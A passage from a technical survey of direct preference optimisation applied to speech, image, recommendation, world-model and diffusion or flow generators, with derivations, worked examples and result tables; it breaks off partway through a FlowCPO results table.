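*Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model that divides a recording into 12.5 frames per second, each with 37 tokens. One token in each frame comes from a codebook of 8,192 entries and mainly carries the words. The other 36 have 21 possible levels each and carry the sound of the voice.

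The DPO loss is computed from the probabilities of the tokens and doesn't include the decoder that turns them into a picture or sound. DPO can therefore teach the generator to choose better tokens, but it can't change what the decoder produces from a given sequence. For example, if the decoder blurs small faces whatever tokens it receives, training on preference labels about faces will not sharpen them.

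The encoder also limits what a developer can use as a winner, because a real recording must first be converted to tokens. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured the effect with the speech model CosyVoice in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. Real recordings scored 4.07 on NISQA, a network that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality. After conversion to CosyVoice's tokens and back, they scored 4.35, almost the same as CosyVoice's own speech at 4.36, so the decoder probably determines much of this score. The conversion also removed most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility.

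Some systems have a further generator between the trained tokens and the decoder. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) describes a model that isolates one voice from a mixture, using one network to choose tokens for the words and another to add tokens for the sound. DPO trains the first network and its encoder, because the words depend on them, while the second network and the decoder stay frozen. If a frozen stage receives the same input under the policy and the reference, its probability cancels in the log-ratio, as the transition probabilities did for robots. Chance can still distort the labels, as it did for the tossed part, because a good choice of word tokens may lose a comparison if the frozen stage happens to render it badly.

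### Removing a concept from an image generator

Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, used DPO to stop LlamaGen from producing particular styles, objects or nudity. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, they had LlamaGen draw a picture from a prompt asking for that style. A vision-language model described the picture without mentioning the style, and LlamaGen drew a second picture from this description. The second picture is the winner and the first is the loser, and the loss scores both under the same prompt. They used 800 pairs for each concept.

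Training with the ordinary loss collapsed. Han and colleagues attribute this to summing the log-likelihoods over all the image tokens, which makes the gradient vary more. Their version divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the image. It also drops random words from the prompt during training, so the model relies less on the exact wording.

When both images have the same number of tokens N, dividing by N is equivalent to replacing β with β/N. For 256 tokens, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.0004. The loss is therefore the same as ordinary DPO with a much smaller β, which the researchers did not include in their comparison of the components.

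The next table shows the results of removing Andy Warhol's style. The scores come from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. A successful method lowers the match with Warhol's style and keeps the match with prompts for other artists.

| Training of LlamaGen | Match with Warhol's style | Match with other artists' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.24 | 27.37 |
| Fine-tuning on safe images | 25.14 | 26.33 |
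| Ordinary DPO | 25.14 | 27.94 |
| DPO with dropped prompt words | 24.43 | 27.27 |
| DPO with dropped prompt words and token averaging | 21.74 | 26.92 |

Despite the reported collapse, ordinary DPO removed as much of the style as fine-tuning did and preserved other styles better. Averaging over tokens made the largest difference for Warhol. It mattered less for Rembrandt, since ordinary DPO had already lowered the match from 25.77 to 21.34 and the full method lowered it to 20.25.

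On 4,703 prompts that often lead to inappropriate images, a detector found 269 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 46 after training. With CRE, a method that intervenes while the model generates, it found 47. Removing one kind of object sometimes damaged the model's pictures of others. After the researchers removed cars, a classifier still recognised 97% of the pictures of four other objects, but it recognised only 64% after they removed dogs and 62% after horses.

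### Speech with fewer invented words

Speech generators of this kind sometimes skip, repeat or invent words. In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 530 million parameters that produces 40 tokens per second from a single codebook. The model generated 20 to 30 candidates for each text and voice sample, and programs ranked them by word errors, similarity to the requested voice, and how steadily the speech followed the text. This gave 156,000 pairs, in which the preferred candidate had to match the text almost exactly and the rejected one had to contain errors.

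The researchers also tested an extra loss term, applied only to the preferred outputs. A few of the network's attention heads track which part of the text the speech has reached, and the term encourages them to move through the text in order.

| Model | Word error rate | Utterances flagged for content errors | Utterances with severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.2% | 29.75% | 4.39% |
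| DPO | 7.0% | 15.01% | 1.42% |
| DPO with the extra term | 5.2% | 11.33% | 0.57% |

The flagged shares overstate how common these errors are, because only about half the flagged utterances contain one. People checked about 53 clips per model and found errors in 24, 10 and 5 of them, which supports the ranking. DPO alone halved the word error rate, but the tracking heads' attention on the same recorded speech barely changed, with a correlation above 0.999.

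Applying the extra term to the losers as well made little difference on the standard test. On 500 harder utterances, such as tongue twisters and phone numbers, this version had a word error rate of 30.2%, compared with 27.0% when the term applied only to winners and 29.7% for ordinary DPO.

Both outputs in these pairs came from the model itself. Vu and colleagues instead used speech from other sources as the winners and CosyVoice's own speech as the losers. With real recordings as winners, DPO at β = 0.1 raised the word error rate from 3.87% to 4.59% on one test and from 4.27% to 6.33% on another. With winners from a stronger speech generator, Qwen3-TTS, it lowered the rates to 3.27% and 2.60%. This difference is consistent with measurements of the codec, which showed that converting speech to tokens removed most of the real recordings' advantage in intelligibility but preserved that of Qwen3-TTS.

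The winners' log-probability fell in both experiments, by 0.35 per token with real recordings and by 0.32 with Qwen3-TTS. A developer could not have used this number alone to tell which run had improved the speech.

Reducing β to 0.01 with the real recordings raised the error rates to 29.78% and 63.02%. A smaller β therefore does not always stabilise training, although dividing by the number of tokens did so in the image experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that Han and colleagues trained for only 30 to 500 steps, which gave the policy less time to move away from the reference.

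*Voxtral TTS* combines two losses. The ordinary DPO loss trains the word tokens. A flow model generates the other 36 tokens of each frame, and because their probabilities are not readily available, the second loss uses a surrogate. After this training, word error rates fell in eight of nine languages, most of all in German, from 4.08% to 0.83%, but rose in Hindi from 3.39% to 4.99%. The score for similarity to the requested voice changed by at most 0.01. Because both losses ran together with continued ordinary training, these results do not show how much the word-token loss contributed.

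### One chosen item against several rejected ones

Recommendation data are different because a person who picks one film from a list rejects all the others in the same comparison. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to this case under the name S-DPO. Its recommender is a language model that is given the user's history and a list of candidates. The model outputs the title of one item, so the probability of its output can be computed exactly.

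The derivation replaces Bradley–Terry with the Plackett–Luce model, which describes whole rankings. Under this model, a person fills the first place by choosing each item with probability proportional to exp(r), then fills the second place from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues had already derived a DPO loss for complete rankings. A recommender usually knows only which item came first. Adding up the probabilities of all rankings that begin with the winner gives

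P(y_w comes first | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j)),

where the sum covers the winner and all the losers.

Now replace each reward with β times the log-ratio plus β · log Z(x). The factor Z(x)^β appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Writing h for the implicit reward, the loss for one comparison is

L = log(1 + Σ_l exp(h_l − h_w)),

with the sum over the losers. With a single loser, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

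S-DPO lowers the log-probabilities of losers with higher implicit rewards more strongly. For example, if the winner has an implicit reward of 0 and three losers have 1, 0 and −1, the losers' exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Adding 1 for the winner gives a total of 5.09, so the loss is log 5.09 ≈ 1.63. The update weights each loser by its exponential divided by 5.09, which gives 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. Three separate DPO pairs would have weights of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so S-DPO concentrates more of its update on the loser with the highest implicit reward.

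If the reference model is uniform, its terms cancel. DPO then has the same form as Bayesian personalised ranking, an established loss for recommenders, and S-DPO has the same form as the softmax loss that many recommenders use.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on music, film and book data. The scores measure how often the model's single recommendation was the item the user chose.

| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
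|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRA, the best earlier language-model recommender | 45.1% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| DPO with one rejected item | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| DPO with three rejected items in separate pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| S-DPO with three rejected items | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

On music and books, ordinary DPO already achieves most of the improvement over LLaRA, and S-DPO scores less than one point higher than DPO with three separate pairs. The gain on films is three points, but the language models' scores on that dataset are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests that there were 95 test cases and that the gain amounts to three more correct recommendations. S-DPO also takes less computation, because it scores four titles where three separate pairs require six. On LastFM, accuracy kept rising as the researchers increased the number of rejected items to 15, the most they tried.

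According to *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025), S-DPO samples rejected items from those the user has no recorded interaction with. These labels can be wrong, because the user may never have heard of such an item or may like it more than the recorded choice.

*Mult-DPO* (2026) handles cases where a user chooses several items at once. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that ten chosen items fill the first ten places is a sum over all 3.6 million orders of those items. *Mult-DPO* describes this approach as infeasible even for moderate numbers of items and uses a multinomial model instead.

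### Predicting the next state

A world model takes an environment's state and an action as context and predicts the next state. A robot can use the model to plan without acting in the real world, but its planner may exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly lets an agent pass through a wall, the planner will route the agent through the wall whenever that is shorter.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting such mistakes with human preferences. A person shown two predicted transitions could say which is more realistic without knowing how to control the robot. They must judge realism rather than success at the task, because otherwise they may prefer the faster route through the wall.

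Writing T_θ for the world model, s for the state and a for the action, the loss for two predicted next states is

L = −log σ(log T_θ(s′_w|s, a) − log T_θ(s′_l|s, a)).

The loss uses no reference model. It assumes that judges' preferences follow the predicted log-likelihood itself, so it does not come from the objective J. Under this assumption, the researchers could also compare transitions from different states.

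For grid puzzles, the model predicts a softmax distribution over the possible tiles for each cell, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the cells' log-probabilities. For continuous states, it predicts a Gaussian with a learned variance. Because the loss has no reference model, its continuous version also depends on the coordinates used to represent the state.

A program supplied all the labels in the experiments by selecting the prediction closer to the true next state, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The experiments therefore do not show how well people would do as labellers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe training on such labels as a diluted form of supervised learning.

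Each preference label carried far less information than a true transition. On four grid puzzles, models trained from scratch on a million preference labels had an average error no higher than that of models trained on 1,000 true transitions. On the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, for example, the error was 0.0181 with preference labels and 0.0198 with true transitions.

The same comparison on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with six state variables, gave mean squared errors of 15.66 with preferences and 15.63 with supervised training. These similar errors show that preferences can train a Gaussian world model, but not that the model is accurate. Both errors were close to zero on a simpler task with a car on a hill, so the two Acrobot models may have similar errors because they share a limitation.

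Comparisons between continuous predictions are also less informative than comparisons between predicted grids of tiles. Two predicted grids often have different tiles in a cell, and one of them may be exactly right, whereas two samples from the same Gaussian usually lie close to its mean and to each other, so they are nearly tied.

A preference label records which of two samples is closer to the true value, but not how far the prediction was from that value. Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two samples are 0.05 and −0.05. The label favours 0.05 whether the true value is 0.001, 0.2 or 2, and the squared-error formula for Gaussians gives the same update in all three cases. The update therefore pushes the mean upwards just as strongly at 0.001, where the prediction was almost perfect, as at 2. A recorded transition would have given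 the true value itself. With several state variables, each update moves the mean only along the line between the two samples, which may be far from the direction of the error.

To use labels more efficiently, RENEW trains three copies of the world model and collects more comparisons in states where their predictions disagree. With 1,600 labels on a 10 × 10 maze, this raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen at random. On Sokoban, 100,000 labels from random states raised a pretrained model's error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while RENEW lowered it to 0.0257.

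RENEW's advantage did not carry over consistently to continuous states. On Acrobot, with two candidates per comparison, the error was 15.09 with random states and 18.59 with RENEW. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the copies is a less reliable sign of error there. They measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but did not test whether a planner could still exploit the repaired models.

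### Real data against generated data

The log-ratio can also improve a generator without any preferences. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, use it to distinguish real images from those that the reference model generates. If the two kinds are equally common, the probability that an image y is real is

p_data(y) / [p_data(y) + p_ref(y)] = σ(log[p_data(y)/p_ref(y)]).

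Their method, DDO, puts the trainable model p_θ in the place of the unknown p_data. Writing ℓ(y) for its log-ratio, the loss is

L = −E_data[log σ(ℓ(y))] − E_ref[log σ(−ℓ(y))].

With unlimited capacity, the minimum is at p_θ = p_data. Suppose there are two possible images, which make up 80% and 20% of the real data, and the reference generates each half the time. The correct classifier gives the first image a probability of 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62 of being real. The model reproduces this probability only if it generates that image 80% of the time.

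DDO scores each image separately, so a normaliser does not cancel as it does between the two outputs of a DPO pair. DDO therefore needs normalised probabilities, which token-based generators provide.

The log-likelihood of an image can reach magnitudes in the thousands, where the logistic function is almost flat. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by a small β and give the second term an adjustable weight. For a suitable weight, the optimum becomes proportional to

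p_ref(y) · [p_data(y)/p_ref(y)]^(1/β).

This is the optimum of J for a reward of log[p_data(y)/p_ref(y)]. When β is below 1, it overshoots the distribution of the real data. In the example, β = 0.5 gives the first image a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.8. The researchers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, where the overshoot at the optimum would be extreme. They train in short rounds and use the best model from each round as the next reference.

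DDO was tested on VAR, an image generator that predicts codebook tokens. The tests used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Guidance, a common way to improve samples, doubles the computation needed to generate an image.

| VAR model | FID before DDO | FID after DDO |
|---|---|---|
| 310 million parameters, no guidance | 11.33 | 3.12 |
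| 310 million parameters, with guidance | 3.71 | 2.54 |
| 2 billion parameters, no guidance | 4.74 | 1.79 |
| 2 billion parameters, with guidance | 1.92 | 1.73 |

The starting models in this table sample from all tokens. VAR normally excludes improbable tokens, which gives the two models FIDs of 3.62 and 2.17 without guidance. The gains from DDO are much smaller when measured against these scores, but after DDO the larger model still does better without guidance than the original does with guidance.

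These results took two rounds of training, each with less than 1% of the original training iterations. Zheng and colleagues also applied DDO to diffusion models with an approximate likelihood, which lowered the FID on 512 × 512 ImageNet images from 1.96 to 1.26. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) used the same objective for text generators.

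## Diffusion and flow models, whose densities are too costly to compute

Many well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion or flow models, and so are some robot policies and molecule generators. These models turn random noise into an output over many small steps. Sampling from them is practical, but computing the density of a given output is too slow for training, so DPO needs a surrogate likelihood.

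### Generating by removing noise

A diffusion model learns from outputs mixed with noise. Let y₀ be a clean image and ε a set of Gaussian random numbers of the same size. The noisy version at level t is

y_t = a_t · y₀ + b_t · ε,

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 and b_t rises from 0 as t goes from 0 to T, often 1,000. The network receives y_t, the level t and the prompt x, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the denoising error ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, x)‖².

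Generation reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise y_T and repeatedly drawing a slightly cleaner image y_{t−1} from a Gaussian. The mean μ_θ(y_t, t, x) of this Gaussian depends on the predicted noise, and its variance g_t² usually follows a fixed schedule.

The density of one complete path Y = (y₀, y₁, …, y_T) is easy to compute, because it is the density of the starting noise times the densities of the steps. But many paths can end at the same image, and the density of that image is an integral over all of them:

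π_θ(y₀|x) = ∫ p_θ(Y|x) dy₁ … dy_T.

For an image of 10,000 numbers generated in 1,000 steps, the integral has 10 million dimensions. With a deterministic version of the sampler, the density can instead be computed by solving a differential equation, but Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, describe this as computationally prohibitive during training.

### From whole paths to denoising errors

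Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues proposed in November 2023, avoids the integral by comparing paths. The derivation below follows the one in *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

It begins by replacing the KL penalty on finished images in J with a KL penalty on paths, which is at least as large. In principle, this does not change the optimal distribution over finished images if the reward depends only on the finished image. The optimal path distribution is then p_ref(Y|x) · exp(r(x, y₀)/β)/Z(x), and integrating over the paths that end at y₀ gives π_ref(y₀|x) · exp(r(x, y₀)/β)/Z(x), as before. However, the policy can usually only approximate the optimal path distribution, because the optimal steps are generally not exactly Gaussian and the optimal starting noise is not exactly the standard noise. The approximation is good when the steps are small and the starting noise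 has little influence on the result.

Both models start from the same noise distribution, so its density cancels in the log-ratio of a path. What remains is a sum over steps, as it was for a robot's trajectory:

log[p_θ(Y|x)/p_ref(Y|x)] = Σ_t log[p_θ(y_{t−1}|y_t, x)/p_ref(y_{t−1}|y_t, x)].

Preference data contain finished images but not the paths behind them. Ideally, one would average this sum over the paths by which the policy could have reached y₀, but sampling such paths is intractable. Diffusion-DPO substitutes the noising process q, which starts from y₀ and adds noise. This is the most consequential approximation. Writing D_θ(y₀) for the KL divergence from the noising paths to the policy's own paths ending at y₀, and D_ref(y₀) for the same quantity under the reference, the average becomes

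log[π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)] − D_θ(y₀) + D_ref(y₀).

Averaging each model's log-density over noising paths gives a lower bound on log π(y₀|x), called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), up to a term that both models share. The surrogate log-ratio is a difference between two such bounds, so it can be too high or too low. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) derives the same correction for a ratio used in reinforcement learning, where reducing the gap D_θ for a good action tightens the approximation. In DPO, training can also raise the margin by increasing D_θ for the loser, which makes the approximation worse without making the loser any less likely. *LLaDA 1.5* argues that the symmetric form of the DPO loss reduces the overall error. This works to the extent that the gaps for the winner and the loser change by similar amounts.

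Evaluating all T steps for every pair would still take a lot of computation. The sum equals T times the average over a randomly chosen step, so one can sample a single noise level instead. But the average is inside the convex function −log σ. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss.

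Suppose two noise levels give margins of 4 and −2, each already multiplied by T. The average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31 and a gradient weight of 0.27. After the change, the average loss is 1.07 and the gradient weights are 0.02 and 0.88 respectively. The bound is tight only if all draws give the same margin, so minimising it also makes the margins more similar across noise levels, which the original loss did not require. Random error in the estimated margin has the same effect. *LLaDA 1.5* shows that even an unbiased estimate of the margin gives a biased loss, and averages several estimates to reduce this bias.

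The last step uses the Gaussian form of the model. Given y_t and y₀, the noising process has a known Gaussian distribution for y_{t−1}. If both models use the variance g_t², the average log-ratio for the step is a difference of squared distances between means, as it was for a deterministic network with added noise. Those distances are proportional to denoising errors, which gives

m_t = −βT·λ_t · {[‖ε_w − ε_θ(y_w,t)‖² − ‖ε_w − ε_ref(y_w,t)‖²] − [‖ε_l − ε_θ(y_l,t)‖² − ‖ε_l − ε_ref(y_l,t)‖²]}

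and the loss −E[log σ(m_t)]. Here y_w,t and y_l,t are the noisy versions of the winner and the loser, and ε_w and ε_l are the noise added to them. The derivation gives λ_t = g_t²/(2b_t²), but developers usually treat it as a constant, which is one more approximation because it changes how much each noise level counts.

For example, suppose the reference model's error is 0.3 on the winner and 0.25 on the loser, and training changes these to 0.299 and 0.2505. With βT·λ_t = 2,500, the margin is 2,500 × 0.0015 = 3.75.

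Given exact densities, an unrestricted policy and unlimited comparisons that cover all outputs, minimising the DPO loss gives the optimum of J. Diffusion-DPO lacks this guarantee, but its margin is still zero when the policy equals the reference, and its updates still favour denoising winners better and losers worse than the reference does.

### Why the two models must share a noise variance

The squared-error formula requires the policy and the reference to add the same amount of noise at each step. Suppose instead that the policy uses a variance of s_t², and let e_w and e_l be the squared distances between the noising process's mean and the model's mean for the winner and the loser. If the two models predict identical means, the correct log-ratios leave a margin of

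−(βT/2) · (1/s_t² − 1/g_t²) · (e_w − e_l).

The other terms are the same for both images and cancel. If the policy's standard deviation is half the reference's, the margin is −3βT(e_w − e_l)/(2g_t²). Finely detailed images are harder to denoise, so if judges prefer them, the margin starts out negative even though the policy's predictions have not changed. Training the variance would also let the policy lower the loss by changing s_t instead of its predictions, as with the single Gaussian.

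Small differences in variance add up along the path. If the policy's standard deviation is 1% larger, the KL divergence is about 0.0001 per coordinate and step. With 10,000 coordinates and 1,000 steps, the total is about 1,000, even if the finished images look the same. As the steps become finer, the divergence grows without limit, and the two path distributions become mutually singular. Li and colleagues therefore assume equal variances and let the models differ only in their means.

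### Giving a deterministic flow random steps

A flow model learns a velocity that carries noise to data. In the common rectified-flow version, the noisy output is y_t = (1 − t)y₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1, and the network v_θ(y_t, t, x) learns to predict the velocity ε − y₀. The model generates an output by following this velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-Medium) is a rectified-flow model.

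The finished output still has a density because the starting noise is random. But each step is deterministic, so when the policy's velocity differs from the reference's, their distributions for that step are mutually singular, and the derivation's log-ratio between them does not exist.

*Linear-DPO* solves this by replacing the deterministic path with a random process that has the same distribution of outputs at every t. For a rectified flow, the network's velocity implies a noise prediction, ε̂ = y_t + (1 − t)v_θ. The new process is

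dy_t = [v_θ + g(t)²/(2t) · ε̂] dt + g(t) dw,

where dw is a small random increment and time runs backwards from 1 to 0. The process adds fresh noise at a rate set by g(t), and the extra term removes predicted noise at a matching rate, so the two effects balance.

Dividing this process into short steps gives Gaussians with equal variances for the policy and the reference. The rest of the derivation then goes through, with velocity errors in place of denoising errors and the coefficient

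βT/(2g²) · (1 + g²(1 − t)/(2t))².

Any value of g can be used, because every value gives the same outputs, but the coefficient depends on g. At t = 0.5 it is 1.125βT for g = 1 and 50.5βT for g = 0.1, and it becomes infinite as g approaches zero. The same flow and the same β therefore give very different margins under different random processes. In practice, developers replace the coefficient with a constant, which hides the choice of g, but β then no longer has a definite meaning as the weight of a KL penalty.

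The conversion also assumes that the velocity exactly solves the flow-matching problem for some distribution, because otherwise ε̂ does not give the correct amount of noise to remove. Preference training can make the policy violate this assumption. The random process in the loss may then have different outputs from the deterministic sampler that the developer runs.

*FlowCPO* describes an extension to flow models, called FlowDPO, that appeared in a January 2025 paper on video generation and predates the work of Li and colleagues, who state that earlier work had left flow models out. Another approach keeps the deterministic sampler and places a smooth density around its output, much as added noise does for a deterministic network. In *D2PO* (2026), the context includes the starting noise as well as the prompt, so the density's normaliser is the same for both candidates and cancels.

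### Linear-DPO's change to the weighting

The gradient of Diffusion-DPO improves the model's fit to the winner and worsens its fit to the loser, with a weight of β̄ · σ(−m), where β̄ = βT·λ_t. Li and colleagues argue that this weighting suits language better than images, because image generators improve through many small corrections over a long period, whereas the sigmoid weight nearly stops training once the model has separated the pairs. They give 2,500 as an example of β̄, far above the values used for text. This factor controls how quickly pairs stop contributing. In the numerical example above, a change of less than half a per cent in each error reduced σ(−m) from 0.5 to 0.023. The factor also multiplies the whole update, so developers need learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸ and have to limit the size of the gradient.

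Their method drops the outer β̄ and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line:

weight = 0.5 − 0.2m, limited to the range from 0.01 to 1.

The lower limit, rather than the line itself, sustains training for longer. The line reaches its lower limit of 0.01 at a margin of 2.45, where the sigmoid is still 0.08. The sigmoid falls below 0.01 only beyond a margin of about 4.6, where the limit keeps the updates larger than they would be under Diffusion-DPO.

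The change also alters where training settles. If 80% of judges prefer one output and the reference is fixed, the updates balance at a margin of 1.5, close to the correct log-odds of 1.39 under the Bradley–Terry model. If more than about 99% prefer it, the updates never balance, because the weight on the majority label cannot fall below 0.01.

Linear-DPO also lets the reference follow the policy slowly. After each update, the new reference is a weighted average of the parameters, with 99.5% of the weight on the old reference and 0.5% on the policy. The loss then keeps the policy close to its recent versions instead of the original model, so the objective J no longer describes the training.

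The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 851,293 image pairs labelled with human preferences. The next table shows average scores from two networks that predict human preferences, using 500 of the dataset's test prompts.

| Training | SD1.5: PickScore | SD1.5: HPSv3 | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2075 | 3.71 | 0.2229 | 6.66 |
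| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2137 | 4.73 | 0.2171 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2119 | 4.38 | 0.2271 | 7.16 |
| Linear-DPO | 0.2177 | 5.25 | 0.2283 | 7.16 |

On SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO did worse than training the model to imitate the preferred images, and Linear-DPO did clearly better than both. On SDXL, imitation made the model worse, probably because many of the preferred images came from weaker models. Diffusion-DPO still improved SDXL, since it learns from the difference between two images. Linear-DPO added little there, and on another set of 1,632 prompts it scored slightly lower than Diffusion-DPO on HPSv3 (6.995 against 6.997).

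The researchers trained SD3-Medium on pairs of higher-quality images from HPDv3, a dataset from the same project as the HPSv3 scorer. Using HPSv3 as the judge, they report competitive win rates against the original model, fine-tuning on the winning images, and Diffusion-DPO. This shows that the flow version works in practice, but a human comparison would be stronger evidence because the scorer and the training data may share biases.

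In separate tests on SD1.5-style training, the linear weight gave a higher PickScore than three curved alternatives. A slowly moving reference did better than a fixed one, but references that kept only 90% or 99% of their parameters at each update did worse.

### Diffusion over discrete symbols

Some diffusion models produce sequences of symbols. They mask symbols rather than adding Gaussian noise, and learn to restore the masked symbols. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Borso, Paglieri and colleagues, 2025) derives D2-DPO, a version of DPO for these models.

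Their model changes state at random moments. A rate R(y, j) describes how often it jumps from state y to state j, so in a short time dt the jump has probability R(y, j) · dt. Time here runs from fully masked at t = 0 to complete at t = 1. The derivation divides time into short steps, follows Diffusion-DPO, and then lets the steps shrink to zero. Each output's log-ratio becomes

Σ_j {R_q(y_t, j) · log[R_θ(y_t, j)/R_ref(y_t, j)] + R_ref(y_t, j) − R_θ(y_t, j)},

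where the sum covers all other states and R_q is the rate at which a process that already knows the finished output would jump. The last two terms account for the probability that no jump occurs.

With masks, the formula becomes much simpler. The schedule fixes how often the model reveals a symbol, so the last two terms cancel. R_q is zero except for the correct symbol, where it is 1/(1 − t). Each hidden position therefore contributes

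1/(1 − t) · log[p_θ(correct symbol)/p_ref(correct symbol)].

Halfway through, at t = 0.5, raising the probability of a hidden symbol from 0.4 to 0.5 contributes 2 · log 1.25 ≈ 0.45. The two models must use the same masking schedule, but there is no noise variance to match. The surrogate still averages over artificial masking paths and applies Jensen's inequality, so it has the same gaps as the continuous version.

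Borso and colleagues tested the loss on a toy problem. The model wrote a whole number as a row of ones followed by zeros, and the preference pairs favoured odd numbers. The share of odd numbers rose above 90%. The share of valid rows dipped at first, then recovered to slightly above its original level. The experiment shows that the loss can shift a discrete diffusion model towards preferred outputs, but it is weak evidence that the loss would work for proteins or music, which the researchers mention as possible uses.

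*LLaDA2.0* (2025), which scales diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters, replaces the log-likelihoods in the DPO loss with ELBOs. *GDSD* (2026) warns that, in reinforcement learning, the bias of such surrogates can make training collapse.

### Rival accounts of what the surrogate optimises

Reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), mainly penalises outputs that the policy produces and the target rarely does. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), mainly penalises outputs that the target favours and the policy rarely produces. When a single Gaussian is fitted to a target with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL tends to place it on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both, with its centre between them.

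*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward KL divergence. Its theorem extends the loss from pairs to many samples from the reference model. The extended loss has the same gradient as KL(p̂* ‖ p̂_θ) over whole paths, where p̂* is proportional to p_ref · exp(r) and p̂_θ to p_θ^β · p_ref^(1−β). The paper concludes that Diffusion-DPO covers many kinds of acceptable image instead of concentrating on the best ones.

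*FlowCPO* instead classifies FlowDPO, which has the same structure, as an implicit reverse-KL method. The two descriptions refer to different parts of DPO. Maximising J means minimising KL(π ‖ π_r), a reverse KL divergence, but the loss fits recorded preferences by maximum likelihood, which is a forward KL problem. Gopalan and colleagues showed that the two can give different results when the policy cannot represent the optimum. In that case training follows the loss, so the forward-KL description is more informative about the outcome of training. But the theorem assumes samples from the reference and applies before the change to single noise levels, so it describes Diffusion-DPO only approximately.

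The 2025 paper's own method, DMPO, reverses the divergence. For a pair with surrogate margin u, its loss is

σ(u) · log[σ(u)/(1 − α)] + σ(−u) · log[σ(−u)/α],

which has its minimum at u = log[(1 − α)/α]. With α = 0.1, this is a margin of 2.2, so the loss has a finite target even when labels never conflict. That target does not depend on the direction of the divergence, because a forward-KL loss with the same α, which treats each label as 90% certain, has its minimum at the same place.

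The direction does change how much each pair affects training. The derivative of the DMPO loss is σ(u) · σ(−u) · (u − u*), where u* is the target. For a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, with u = −5, this derivative has size 0.05, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DPO. Such pairs therefore have little effect on DMPO training, which may help if their labels are wrong but slows learning if the labels are correct.

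Reversing the divergence also weakens the case for using Jensen's inequality, because the new loss is convex only over a limited range of margins, from about −0.7 to 3.3 when α = 0.1. The researchers assume that this range is wide enough to contain the margins that occur in training, but margins from single noise levels can easily fall outside it. With β̄ = 2,500, a difference in denoising error of 0.0003 in the wrong direction is enough to put a margin outside the range.

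On SD1.5 with the Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO has a PickScore of 0.2165, between Diffusion-DPO's 0.2119 and Linear-DPO's 0.2177. On HPSv2, another preference predictor, DMPO scores 0.2705, lower than Diffusion-DPO's 0.2723. The DMPO figures come from its own paper and the others from *Linear-DPO*, so small differences may be due to the test set-up.

FlowCPO starts openly from forward KL and abandons the Bradley–Terry model. It defines two velocity fields from the trained velocity v_θ and a slowly moving copy v_old:

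- (1 − β)v_old + βv_θ, which learns to match the winners;
- (1 + β)v_old − βv_θ, which learns to match the losers.

In this method, β sets how far apart the two fields are and is not a KL weight. The loss adds the two squared errors. Because v_θ enters the second field with a minus sign, fitting that field to the losers pushes v_θ away from them. If the winner and the loser give target velocities u_w and u_l at the same point, and both errors have equal weight, the loss is smallest at v_θ = v_old + (u_w − u_l)/(2β). The push is therefore finite. In contrast, a simplified FlowDPO loss that subtracts the loser's squared error from the winner's, without a logistic function, has no lower bound.

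Han, Liao and colleagues prove that the FlowCPO loss plus a constant is an upper bound on their forward-KL objective. The proof requires linear interpolation and a shared limit on how sharply the velocity fields can vary. The constant grows exponentially with that limit, so the bound may be very loose, and reducing the loss may not reduce the forward KL divergence itself.

In one set of experiments, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on image pairs generated by the reference model, with a separate run for each skill. In the other, they used images from other models. GenEval tests whether the image contains the requested objects and attributes, and the text score measures whether it spells requested words correctly. All results below use the same moderate level of guidance towards the prompt.

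| Training | Own images: GenEval | Own images: text | Other models' images: GenEval | Other models' images: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
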